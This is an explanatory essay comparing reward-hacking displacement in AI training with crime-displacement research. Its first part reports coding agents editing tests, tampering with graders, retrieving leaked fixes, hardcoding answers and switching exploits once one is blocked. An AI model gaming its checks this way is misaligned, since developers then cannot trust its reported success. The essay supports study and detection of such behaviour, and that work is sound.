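# Does Blocking One Reward Hack Push AI Systems into Others?

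## Reward hacking and what could happen when an exploit is blocked

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that does not accomplish what a system's designers intended. Researchers use the term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, and many call the same thing "specification gaming." An exploit is a particular way of doing this. Developers usually block an exploit when they find it, but the system may then switch to another exploit instead of cheating less. Criminologists have long asked whether crime prevention has the same effect, which they call displacement.

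### How reinforcement learning works

A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes to earn higher rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the system's policy, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible actions in each situation. When faced with the mug, for example, the robot might grip it with probability 0.7 and knock it over with probability 0.1. The training algorithm runs many rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, scores them, and makes the actions in the high-scoring ones more probable. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces a high-scoring rollout in the same way whether the score came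 from skill or a trick.

Designers would like to train on the true reward, which measures whether the system actually did the task. But for most tasks nobody can compute it thousands of times an hour, so they train on a proxy reward instead. For computer programs, the proxy is often a set of automatic tests. For chatbot answers, it is often a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores answers in their place. Either proxy can differ from the true reward, because tests cover only some inputs and a reward model can pick up people's preference for a confident tone as well as for correct answers.

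Developers often add a brake. In their survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual training objective for a reward model as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, normally the one that training started from. The second term is the KL penalty. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. When $\beta$ is large, the policy will take up an exploit it hardly ever used before only if the exploit earns a very high proxy reward. Some recent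 work omits the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, and then little besides the length and step size of training limits how far the policy can move from the reference. Optimisation pressure means how strongly training moves a policy towards whatever earns more proxy reward.

### What counts as a hack

The best-known early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained on those points and found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored about 20 percent more than human players. The researchers had used the score as a proxy reward, assuming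 it would reflect the true reward, which was finishing the race.

Usage of the term varies. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition, from Joar Skalse and co-authors, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. By that definition, an agent that cheats only on tasks it could never have solved is not reward hacking, because cheating doesn't lower its true reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead separates exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", which means cheating on a task set in a prompt. A chatbot that learns to flatter because its reward model scores flattery highly is exploiting a faulty reward but not gaming a task. A model can also game a user's task when no training reward is at stake, and it may have learned to do so from something other than a faulty reward. The broad sense of reward hacking covers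 both, which suits a developer who wants to eliminate whatever cheating they find. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because fixing the training reward may not stop cheating that has another cause.

Most current examples of reward hacking come from coding agents, which are language models that read a repository of code, run commands and edit files over many steps. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained one on real bug reports. The agent received the code from before the repair, and a test script decided whether its fix passed. The team had already closed several known leaks, for instance by deleting later commits that would reveal the repair. An automated review still found that the agent tampered with the tests in 3.69% of its attempts, tampered with the grading machinery in 8.25%, and retrieved an existing solution in 4.32%.

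Pass rates differed between those behaviours. Rollouts with altered tests passed 47.29% of the time and rollouts that retrieved a solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts. These figures are correlations and do not establish that tampering lowered the chance of a pass, since agents may tamper mainly when a task is going badly. When an exploit does help earn reward, it can appear in a far larger share of the rewarded rollouts, which training reinforces, than of all rollouts. *Maco-RL* (2026) records an early training run in which agents copied leaked reference code in 12.33% of rollouts on one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a positive reward.

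### A coding agent that alters its tests

In a simplified example, a developer gives such an agent a program with a bug, a description of the bug, and tests that currently fail but should pass once the bug is fixed. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In some rollouts, the agent edits the tests until they pass and doesn't fix the bug. Those rollouts earn a reward of 1, so training makes test editing more common, and eventually the developer notices.

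The developer can respond in several ways. Hardening changes the environment so that the exploit no longer works, for example by having the grader restore the original test files before running them. A penalty leaves the files editable but takes reward away from any rollout that a detector (a program, a model or a person) labels as a hack. Reward-model correction applies when a learned reward model does the scoring, and removes a bias from that model, such as a preference for longer answers. The developer can also add instructions to the prompt telling the agent not to edit the tests.

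If the block works, in the narrow sense that altering the tests no longer earns reward, the model has to do something else in the rollouts where it used to alter them.

The agent may do the task, as the developer hopes. The policy must be able to find the repair at least some of the time, because training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does.

A model that can no longer alter the tests may fail honestly, either leaving them failing or reporting that it could not fix the bug. The proxy reward drops and becomes more accurate, while the true reward stays the same because the rollouts with altered tests never fixed the bug either.

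An agent may switch to another exploit when one is blocked. If it can no longer change the tests, for example, it might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or look for a published fix. Writers on AI safety argue more generally that optimisation tends to settle on the nearest unblocked strategy. Displacement occurs when blocking one exploit makes others more common.

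Blocking one exploit may also reduce other kinds of reward hacking. An agent that can no longer gain reward by altering tests might hardcode fewer answers, even though nobody blocked hardcoding. Criminologists call the equivalent effect in crime prevention a diffusion of benefits.

The agent may also keep altering tests after this has stopped working. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, has a rubric that separates whether a hack is present from whether it is effective. In its example, an agent weakens a graded test, which the grader then overwrites. Under hardening alone, such attempts may persist for a while, since the only penalty is the missing reward.

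Blocking one exploit can lead a model to switch to another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a second model as a judge that accepted certain empty answers as correct. They then repeated four runs with one exploit rejected by rule. In two of them, they blocked the exploit that had taken over the original run. A different exploit took over instead, and the first takeover came only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs, which lasted 300 steps. In the other two, they blocked an exploit that the judge accepted very readily but that had not taken over, and the same exploit took over as before. Four runs are few, and the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy to use 14 kinds of exploit, so a substitute was always available. A policy with fewer alternatives might have had no other exploit to switch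 to.

An agent can also switch exploits within a single rollout, without any training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave existing coding models 20 hard repair tasks in a sandbox that contained no leaked answer. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, and when the obvious place was empty, the models often looked elsewhere. By contrast, *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a successful block. During training, an agent had learned to overwhelm a model-based judge with strings of complicated code. One additional style check stopped this and, by the team's account, prevented further reward hacking.

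### The exact question

These outcomes can occur together because a policy is a set of probabilities. The same block can lead to repairs on easy bugs, honest failures on some hard ones and new exploits on the rest. The useful question is therefore whether total hacking falls after a block, and how much less it falls than the targeted exploit does.

Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts the agent alters its tests in 200 and uses some other exploit in 50. After the block, it alters no tests but uses other exploits in 130, so the total falls by 120, from 250 to 130. The 80 additional uses of other exploits are displaced hacks. That is 0.4 for each test edit prevented, a figure known as the displacement ratio. The block helped, but less than the disappearance of test editing would suggest. If the other exploits had instead fallen from 50 to 30, the total would have dropped by 220, more than the 200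 test edits prevented, and the ratio would be −0.1. A ratio above 1 would mean that the block had increased the total number of hacks. This all assumes that the block caused the change in the other exploits. They might have become more common anyway as training went on, so a comparison with an unblocked run is needed.

### When the exploit disappears from the logs

In each of these cases, a developer who looks only for altered tests sees the count fall to zero. The pass rate cannot fully distinguish the outcomes either, because a hardcoded answer passes just as a repair does. The right next step depends on which outcome occurred. If the agent now repairs bugs, the problem is solved. If it fails honestly, it needs more training or easier tasks, and the lower score is no cause for alarm. If it has switched to another exploit, the developer has replaced an exploit with a known signature with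 one that has no known signature, and every further step of training reinforces the new exploit.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted reference solutions and test files in 89 tasks and recorded every access to them. OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs with no special instruction, in 15.9% when the prompt asked it in general terms to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when the prompt told it not to access solution or test files. The researchers monitored only the planted files, so they call their rates a lower bound on hacking. The zero does not rule out other hacks, because an agent that obeyed the instruction and cheated another way would have counted as honest. A low rate on one kind of exploit also does not predict a low rate on another. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks,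 the models hacked 78 to 100% of the tasks on the one whose tests contradict the task description and at most 2% on the other.

The Qwen Team's results raise the same problem on a larger scale. The team penalised rollouts that matched a list of known shortcuts and compared the outcome with training without the penalty. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% of rollouts to 0.56%, while passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. Many of the additional unflagged passes are probably real repairs. But the team calls a pass "clean" if the monitor did not flag it, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from the list would also count as clean.

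The team looked for such shortcuts. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent read a sample of rollouts, prioritizing those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new patterns to the list. This makes it less likely that many shortcuts went unnoticed, but does not rule it out. Searching can reveal unknown exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes a search that found many exploit paths that its developers had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

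## What crime-prevention studies found about displacement

For much of the twentieth century, most criminologists expected that offenders who were prevented from committing one crime would commit another instead. Weisburd and Green explain in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (1995) that opportunities for crime seemed almost unlimited and offenders seemed driven to take them, so removing a few opportunities was expected to achieve little. On this view, a lock or a patrol changes where and how people commit crimes but not how many they commit. Police officers often agreed. When researchers in Minneapolis concentrated patrol cars on particular blocks, officers often said that crime was "just moving around the corner."

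### Types of displacement

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto described five types of displacement, which researchers still use. If a housing estate fits stronger door locks, a burglar might go to another estate (spatial displacement), come at an hour when residents leave their doors open (temporal), pick the flats that did not get new locks (target), climb in through a window (tactical), or give up burglary and steal cars (offence).

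Tactical displacement most closely matches switching exploits, since only the method changes. Offence displacement is a looser match, but it also involves doing something different rather than the same thing elsewhere.

### Diffusion of benefits

By the early 1990s a number of studies had found less displacement than the old assumption predicted. After Germany introduced helmet laws, for example, motorcycle thefts fell, probably because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), argued that researchers had concentrated on defending prevention against the charge of displacement and overlooked the opposite effect. Crime sometimes also fell in places, at times or against targets that the measure did not cover. Other writers had called this a "halo" effect or a "free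 bonus", and Clarke and Weisburd proposed "diffusion of benefits" as the standard term.

Their examples include a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. In a university library, an electronic security system protected the books but could not detect stolen audiovisual cassettes, yet thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books.

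Such cases show that diffusion is possible, but not how common it is. As Clarke and Weisburd acknowledged, nobody had set out to measure it, and researchers had noticed each case by chance. An untargeted crime can also decline for unrelated reasons. Thefts and robberies fell in London Underground stations with new cameras and also in nearby stations without them. The evaluators took the decline in the nearby stations for a coincidence, but Clarke and Weisburd thought it could just as easily have been diffusion. A before-and-after comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

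### What 102 evaluations found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) gives the broadest count. It reviews evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the surroundings so that crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The review started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 gave some information about displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Many of these provided several observations because they looked in several places or for several types. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, a fairly low standard that does not require proof of a cause.

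They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the breakdown by type:

| Type | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
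| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

These percentages are shares of observations, and each observation counts once whether it involved five extra burglaries or five hundred. The 26 percent therefore does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. At least 274 of the 572 observations, or 48 percent, showed neither effect.

The even balance between displacement and diffusion also depends on the spatial observations, which make up nearly half the total. Without them, displacement appears in 84 of 300 observations (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). Of the five types in this table, the usual summary that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement holds only for crime that might move to another street. The other four types include the two that most resemble a switch between exploits.

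Counting cases does not show whether prevention still had a net benefit where displacement occurred. To find out, Guerette and Bowers took 13 studies with enough data and compared the change in crime in the treated area with the change nearby, using a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. Where crime moved, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented, so prevention still reduced crime overall. This result, too, concerns only spatial displacement.

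Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. John Eck's 1993 review covered 33 studies and found substantial displacement in only three. René Hesseling's 1994 review covered 55 studies, 40 percent of which reported no displacement. The other 33 or so reported at least some, so how common displacement appears depends heavily on whether a reviewer counts any displacement or only a large amount.

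CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some form of it. This is double Guerette and Bowers's figure, but they counted observations rather than studies, and their studies averaged between five and six observations each. A study that found displacement in just one observation would raise their percentage only slightly, whereas CREST would count it as a study that found displacement.

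CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. This comparison is weak because the two percentages come from different sets of studies, and because researchers may be more likely to write about diffusion once they have noticed it.

### When offenders change their methods

The evidence on tactical displacement is limited. With only 49 observations, the gap between 11 cases of displacement and 6 of diffusion could easily be due to chance, and most of the evaluations had designs too weak to reliably estimate changes in method. The figures show that offenders do not visibly change tactics every time, but they do not establish a rate that could be applied to another field.

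CREST found tactical displacement in two studies of burglary prevention that involved measures such as stronger doors, and in a study of maritime security in which pirates changed their tactics. In a 2004 evaluation of alley gates, which keep burglars away from the backs of houses, Kate Bowers and two co-authors tracked how burglars got in over time. Entry through the front and by other routes became more frequent, but not immediately, so an evaluation that covered only the first months would have missed the change. Although the gates caused some burglars to change their method, crime in the area still fell substantially.

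In other cases offenders did not seem to find a substitute. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites new identification procedures in Sweden that greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no sign of a rise in a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up. Robberies at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles fell in the early 1990s after security improved, and bank robberies did not increase in response. A larger sample comes from the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods. Researchers found signs of offence displacement in at most 5 percent of the zones around these neighbourhoods, and signs of offence diffusion in 21 to 25 percent. In Guerette and Bowers's table, by contrast, offence displacement was more common than offence diffusion. The New Deal programme did much more than block particular crimes, which may account for some of the difference.

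### Trials and reviews of focused policing

Most of the stronger evidence concerns police patrols. Hot-spots policing concentrates officers in hot spots, which are small places, often single blocks, with unusually high crime. Researchers look for displacement by counting crimes in a catchment area, usually the streets immediately around the hot spot.

For a long time, crime-prevention studies measured displacement only as an afterthought. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd and colleagues (2010) describe what they believed was the first attempt to make it a primary outcome. They chose two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a high concentration of drug and violent crime and the other with a concentration of prostitution. Police kept an unusually heavy presence at both so that the intervention would be strong enough to displace crime, and the researchers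 studied the nearby catchment areas. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the benefits spread to the catchment areas of both sites, and general disorder also fell there. However, both sites were street markets in a single city, and the study was designed to examine immediate movement to nearby streets, not distant ones.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate and, unlike a simple count of cases, gives more weight to the more precise ones. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues carried one out for policing aimed at particular areas in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011). They found 44 eligible studies, but only 16 gave before-and-after crime counts for a treated area, a comparison area and a catchment area, according to their longer report. In those 16, crime fell significantly in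 the treated areas. The change in the catchment areas leaned towards diffusion but was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could account for it.

The researchers concluded that diffusion "appears to be the more likely outcome." A more cautious reading is that the pooled studies detected no displacement and no certain diffusion. A 2014 meta-analysis of 20 studies of interventions in areas larger than hot spots likewise found a significant drop in crime where the interventions took place, but no significant displacement or diffusion around them.

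Later reviews of hot-spots policing reached more confident conclusions. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* summarises a 2019 review of 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials, and concludes that the benefits are more likely to spread to adjacent areas than crime is to be displaced there. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020), in *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, reached the same conclusion about programmes in which police analyse a local problem and design a response to it. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2018 that hot-spots policing reduces crime "without simply displacing" it (quoted in Braga and Weisburd, 2020).

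Turchan and Braga (2024), in *The effects of hot spots policing on violence*, reviewed 38 tests from 32 studies and found that violence fell in the treated places, with no evidence that it moved elsewhere. Their data came from an earlier review, so this is a closer analysis of existing evidence, not independent confirmation. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at problems such as vacant lots and public drinking, and included nearly twice as many studies as the previous review of the subject. They found that crime fell and that the reductions extended to surrounding areas. Programmes that changed conditions at a hot spot had the largest effects, whereas aggressive enforcement of minor offences did not significantly reduce crime.

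These reviews all agree, but several of them include the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were independent.

### The Bogotá experiment

The most serious contrary evidence comes from a very large trial in Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016 the city government planned to concentrate patrols and municipal services on high-crime streets, partly because criminologists expected the benefits to spread. Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to test this expectation (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). They randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections, to doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. The treatment lasted eight months.

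An earlier version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), reports that police nearly doubled patrol time on 756 street segments, adding 77 minutes a day to the usual 92. The city hired no extra officers, but each patrol area had about 130 segments, so the others lost little patrol time. The researchers grouped the untreated streets by their distance from a treated one (up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and farther away). If crime moved a short distance, it would rise on the near streets relative to the far ones. They also followed 77,848 segments outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it, which let them detect increases too small to see on any single street.

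In the published results, neither measure produced a meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime. The estimates suggest a modest drop on the treated streets and a rise nearby, especially in property crime. The researchers could rule out a total reduction of more than 2 percent.

The 2019 version's best estimate was that the treated streets had about 100 fewer reported crimes over the eight months, while the city as a whole had about 800 more. Neither change was statistically significant. Together they imply about 900 additional crimes on other streets and a displacement ratio of 9, far above the point at which prevention does harm, but the ratio is almost meaningless because its denominator is so close to zero. The upper limit on the total reduction in crime is much more certain, and it makes the large spillover benefits that the city had hoped for unlikely.

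In the 2019 estimates, property crimes rose by 990 in total while violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. The researchers suggest that a planned theft can move to another street more easily than an impulsive assault. If so, Turchan and Braga's finding does not contradict Bogotá's, because they studied only violence.

The 75 street segments that received both patrols and services did much better, with crime falling by 45.6 percent, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP). In 2019, Blattman and colleagues had estimated the fall at 57 percent but advised caution because the group was small and other estimation methods did not reliably reproduce the result.

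Criminals seem to have moved in response to enforcement in places besides Bogotá. Blattman and colleagues cite a study of Mexico in which drug trafficking shifted to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. A large trial in Medellín, Colombia, found small direct effects and no beneficial spillover. But researchers found no evidence that crime moved to other areas when police guarded parts of London and Buenos Aires around the clock.

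### Why studies may miss displacement

Even a well-designed policing study would have trouble detecting displaced crime, because the crime can spread thinly. Weisburd and Green tried to find it in the Minneapolis experiment, which randomly assigned 110 hot spots to extra patrols or normal policing. Calls to the police about crime fell by 19 percent in the hot spots with extra patrols and by 6 percent in the others. In one hot spot, the year-to-year change was 49 calls. The surrounding two blocks had 1,116 calls in a year, so if all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by about 4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

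Displacement is even harder to detect when researchers search for it more widely. Clarke and Weisburd quote Ken Pease, a British criminologist, who imagined burglars responding to a new obstacle by taking up robbery, cheque fraud or drug dealing. Each of those crimes would rise so little that "even total displacement would be undetectable."

Displacement and diffusion can also cancel out. If extra patrols drive 30 burglaries into the next street and prevent 30 others there, that street's count stays the same, and a researcher would record no effect even though both effects were quite large.

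The layout of an experiment can hide displacement as well. In Minneapolis, Weisburd and Green examined the 20 hot spots where calls had fallen significantly, including seven with no extra patrols. The catchment areas of nine overlapped at least partly. The original researchers had kept the hot spots far enough apart to prevent patrols in one from affecting another, but requiring two clear blocks around each would have left them with many fewer to study. Eck pointed out that crime might also move from a treated area into its comparison area, which would make the comparison area look worse and the treatment look better than it was.

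Blattman and colleagues add that hot-spots studies are typically small, with a median of fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Some look for spillovers only within one or two blocks of the hot spots, or only after the extra policing has ended. They judge that the combined margin of error of the earlier studies is almost certainly wide enough to include large harmful spillovers. Among the nine hot-spots studies with more than 15 comparison units, they counted six with evidence of diffusion and three with evidence of displacement.

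Studies can miss displaced crime if offenders move to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that victims seldom notice or report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud and shoplifting as examples of such crimes. It accepts that published findings may therefore understate displacement, but still considers displacement a much smaller problem than people once believed.

Evaluations can also make a measure look weaker than it was, because if its benefits spread to the comparison area, crime falls there too. Clarke and Weisburd made this point about older studies, whose evaluators may therefore have missed some of this diffusion as well as some displacement. Weisburd and Green still worried mainly about a bias towards finding no displacement, since most researchers looked for displacement only after showing that a measure worked, and used studies designed to test the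 measure.

AI developers can avoid part of this difficulty because they can record every rollout and run the same training with and without a block, while crime researchers cannot rerun a year in a city. But Pease's problem still applies. If a block stops 200 test edits and the agent spreads 200 new hacks evenly over 20 other exploits, each exploit gains only 10, and a developer who checks them one at a time may see nothing unusual.

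## Why some blocked offenders switch and others stop

Guerette and Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of their observations and no sign of it in the rest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes the difference to how motivated an offender is, how well they know the alternatives, and whether another opportunity is nearby.

### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

People who steal to pay for drugs, or who live off crime, are likely to look for another target when they lose one, and some will learn a new method. Opportunistic offenders more often stop. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. After police patrols and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered only because it was an easy way to make money.

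*Mythbuster*, a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), makes the same point with a term from economics. Displacement requires crime to be inelastic, as if a shoplifter had to steal a fixed number of items whatever the shops did. Much crime is elastic and happens because an easy opportunity came up. Crime by organised groups such as human traffickers is less elastic, because they have more money at risk and enough contacts to move their business to another region.

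Even motivated offenders tend to stay with what they know. Displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original crime, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay. Offenders are also less likely to switch to methods very different from their own. A burglar who has always used unlocked doors has to learn to pick locks once residents lock their doors, and even a determined one will commit fewer burglaries while learning.

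Clarke and Weisburd describe a case in which an opportunity for crime opened instead of closing. Between 1978 and 1981, cheque fraud spread through Toronto and Quebec after banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques. According to the criminologist Pierre Tremblay, a few small teams committed most of it, and most of their members were already professional credit-card fraudsters. They had the skills and noticed the opportunity at about the same time. The fraud subsided once the banks improved their warnings about stolen cheques.

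Payment cards with chips illustrate the third condition, a nearby opportunity. A chip makes a card hard to copy for use in a shop, but the chip isn't used when a customer types the card number into a website. A fraudster with stolen card numbers can use them online with little new skill, so that is an obvious place to look for displaced fraud.

In 1987 Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke gave a more general account of what makes one crime a substitute for another. Each kind of crime has its own mix of opportunities, drawbacks and benefits, which they called its choice-structuring properties. Hesseling writes in *Displacement* that offenders are most likely to move to crimes that are familiar or that share these properties with the blocked one. This may explain why German motorcycle thieves did not turn to other vehicles after the helmet law. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither cars nor bicycles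 offered the same thrill, that cars were harder to steal, and that bicycles were less useful for getting around.

### Deterrence and discouragement

Clarke and Weisburd identify two processes behind the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their risk of being caught. In the university library, users apparently did not know that only the books carried tags. In a New Jersey electronics warehouse, security staff counted the video recorders and camcorders every day. Thefts of those items fell, and so did thefts of other goods, seemingly because employees did not know which goods were counted. Annoying phone calls fell by about 20 percent in parts of New Jersey when the phone company introduced caller identification, although only 1 or 2 percent of customers had bought the device.

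Discouragement occurs when a crime no longer seems worth the effort, even though the risk of arrest hasn't changed. On one British housing estate, many burglars had been after the cash in coin-operated gas and electricity meters. The utilities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the whole estate. A burglar could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins. But replacing the meters was one of several measures introduced together, so its share of the effect is uncertain.

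These explanations are plausible, but researchers mostly inferred them from crime figures, not from interviews with offenders. Deterrence of this kind can also fade, because it depends on offenders overestimating their risk of being caught. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 13* reports that when Britain introduced the breathalyser, drunk driving at first fell by more than the real risk of a test justified, then rose again as drivers learned how seldom the police stopped anyone.

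### Household gas and suicide in Britain

The best-known test of displacement concerns suicide rather than crime. Household gas in Britain contained carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed starting in the 1960s. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that blocking an opportunity need not cause displacement, even when people are deeply motivated. No other method combined the choice-structuring properties of gas, which was in the home and required little planning.

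Their figures imply that suicides by methods other than gas rose slightly, from about 3,430 in 1963 to nearly 3,700 in 1975. Gas accounted for about 2,290 deaths in 1963, and the increase in other methods amounts to roughly 0.12 additional deaths for each gas suicide prevented.

Other researchers found more substitution. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already noted that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. A later re-analysis by Gunnell and co-authors, cited in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, found that increases among women and younger men partly offset the decline. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, calculate that the suicide rate in England and Wales fell by 93 percent for gas and rose by 28 percent for other methods. Those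 percentages, applied to the 1963 deaths, would give a displacement ratio of about 0.45. The policy would still have saved many lives, but it would be wrong to say there was no displacement.

Even that ratio assumes that the change in the gas supply caused the whole increase, which Dutch figures in the same review make doubtful. Between 1962 and 1973, gas suicides in the Netherlands fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose from about 52 to 86 per million. The rise was 2.5 times the fall, but substitution can add at most one death by another method for each gas suicide prevented. Something else was driving up the Dutch rate, and it could have affected Britain too. Across 62 studies from 26 countries, Lim and colleagues found no shift to other methods as large as the decline in the restricted one, and attributed the changes in other methods to longer-term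 trends.

### Steering locks on new cars and on all cars

West Germany and Britain both introduced steering column locks, which prevent a thief from steering a parked car without the key. By mid-1962, West German law required a protective device, in practice this lock, on every car and on all but the slowest motorcycles, including those already on the road. British manufacturers agreed to fit the lock only to new cars, starting in 1970.

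In Britain, steering column locks protected the cars that had them, and theft moved to the others. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that new cars made up 20.9 percent of stolen vehicles in a study sample in 1969 but only 5.1 percent in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled. National vehicle thefts rose by 42 percent, though not all of that was displacement, because thefts had been rising since the 1960s, as the later government report *Reducing criminal opportunity* notes. Switching was easy because unprotected cars stood in the same streets, served the same purpose and required no new skills. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, an account of the British research, recommended securing all cars at the same time.

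West Germany had done so, and thefts of all motor vehicles were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960. Webb explains that the 63 percent fall for cars given in older publications came from comparing a total that included motorcycles with one that left them out. The immediate effect on cars alone is unknown. Over the following decades, thefts per registered car stayed low.

But thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew until they made up 70 percent of West German vehicle thefts in 1980. Webb interprets this partly as displacement from cars. The slowest mopeds needed no lock, and a thief could break a motorcycle's lock by forcing the handlebars, or just wheel the motorcycle away. If Webb is right, some thieves still switched after every car was protected, though to a less convenient substitute.

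Motivation also seems to matter. In the British figures, a growing share of stolen cars was never recovered. Webb takes this as a sign that the locks had stopped many people who wanted a car for one evening, but fewer of those who stole for profit. Some owners of the missing cars, however, were probably committing insurance fraud.

### Vehicle trackers, hidden and advertised

Lojack is a small radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while other crime hardly changed. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau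 of Economic Research. Because thieves could not avoid the protected cars, cars without the device became safer too, and the people who bought it received less than 10 percent of the benefit.

Starting in 2001, Ford installed Lojack trackers in certain new models in four Mexican states and advertised the fact, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurance records to compare thefts before and after. In the four states, thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or 119 a year. In states without the system, thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent, or 22 a year, with the increase concentrated in the nearest states. There were therefore about 18 more thefts elsewhere for every 100 fewer in the four states.

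Thieves apparently moved to other states rather than to other models. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the market for stolen parts, where much of the demand was for parts that fit a particular model. For a thief supplying that market, the same Ford 300 kilometres away was a better substitute than a different car nearby.

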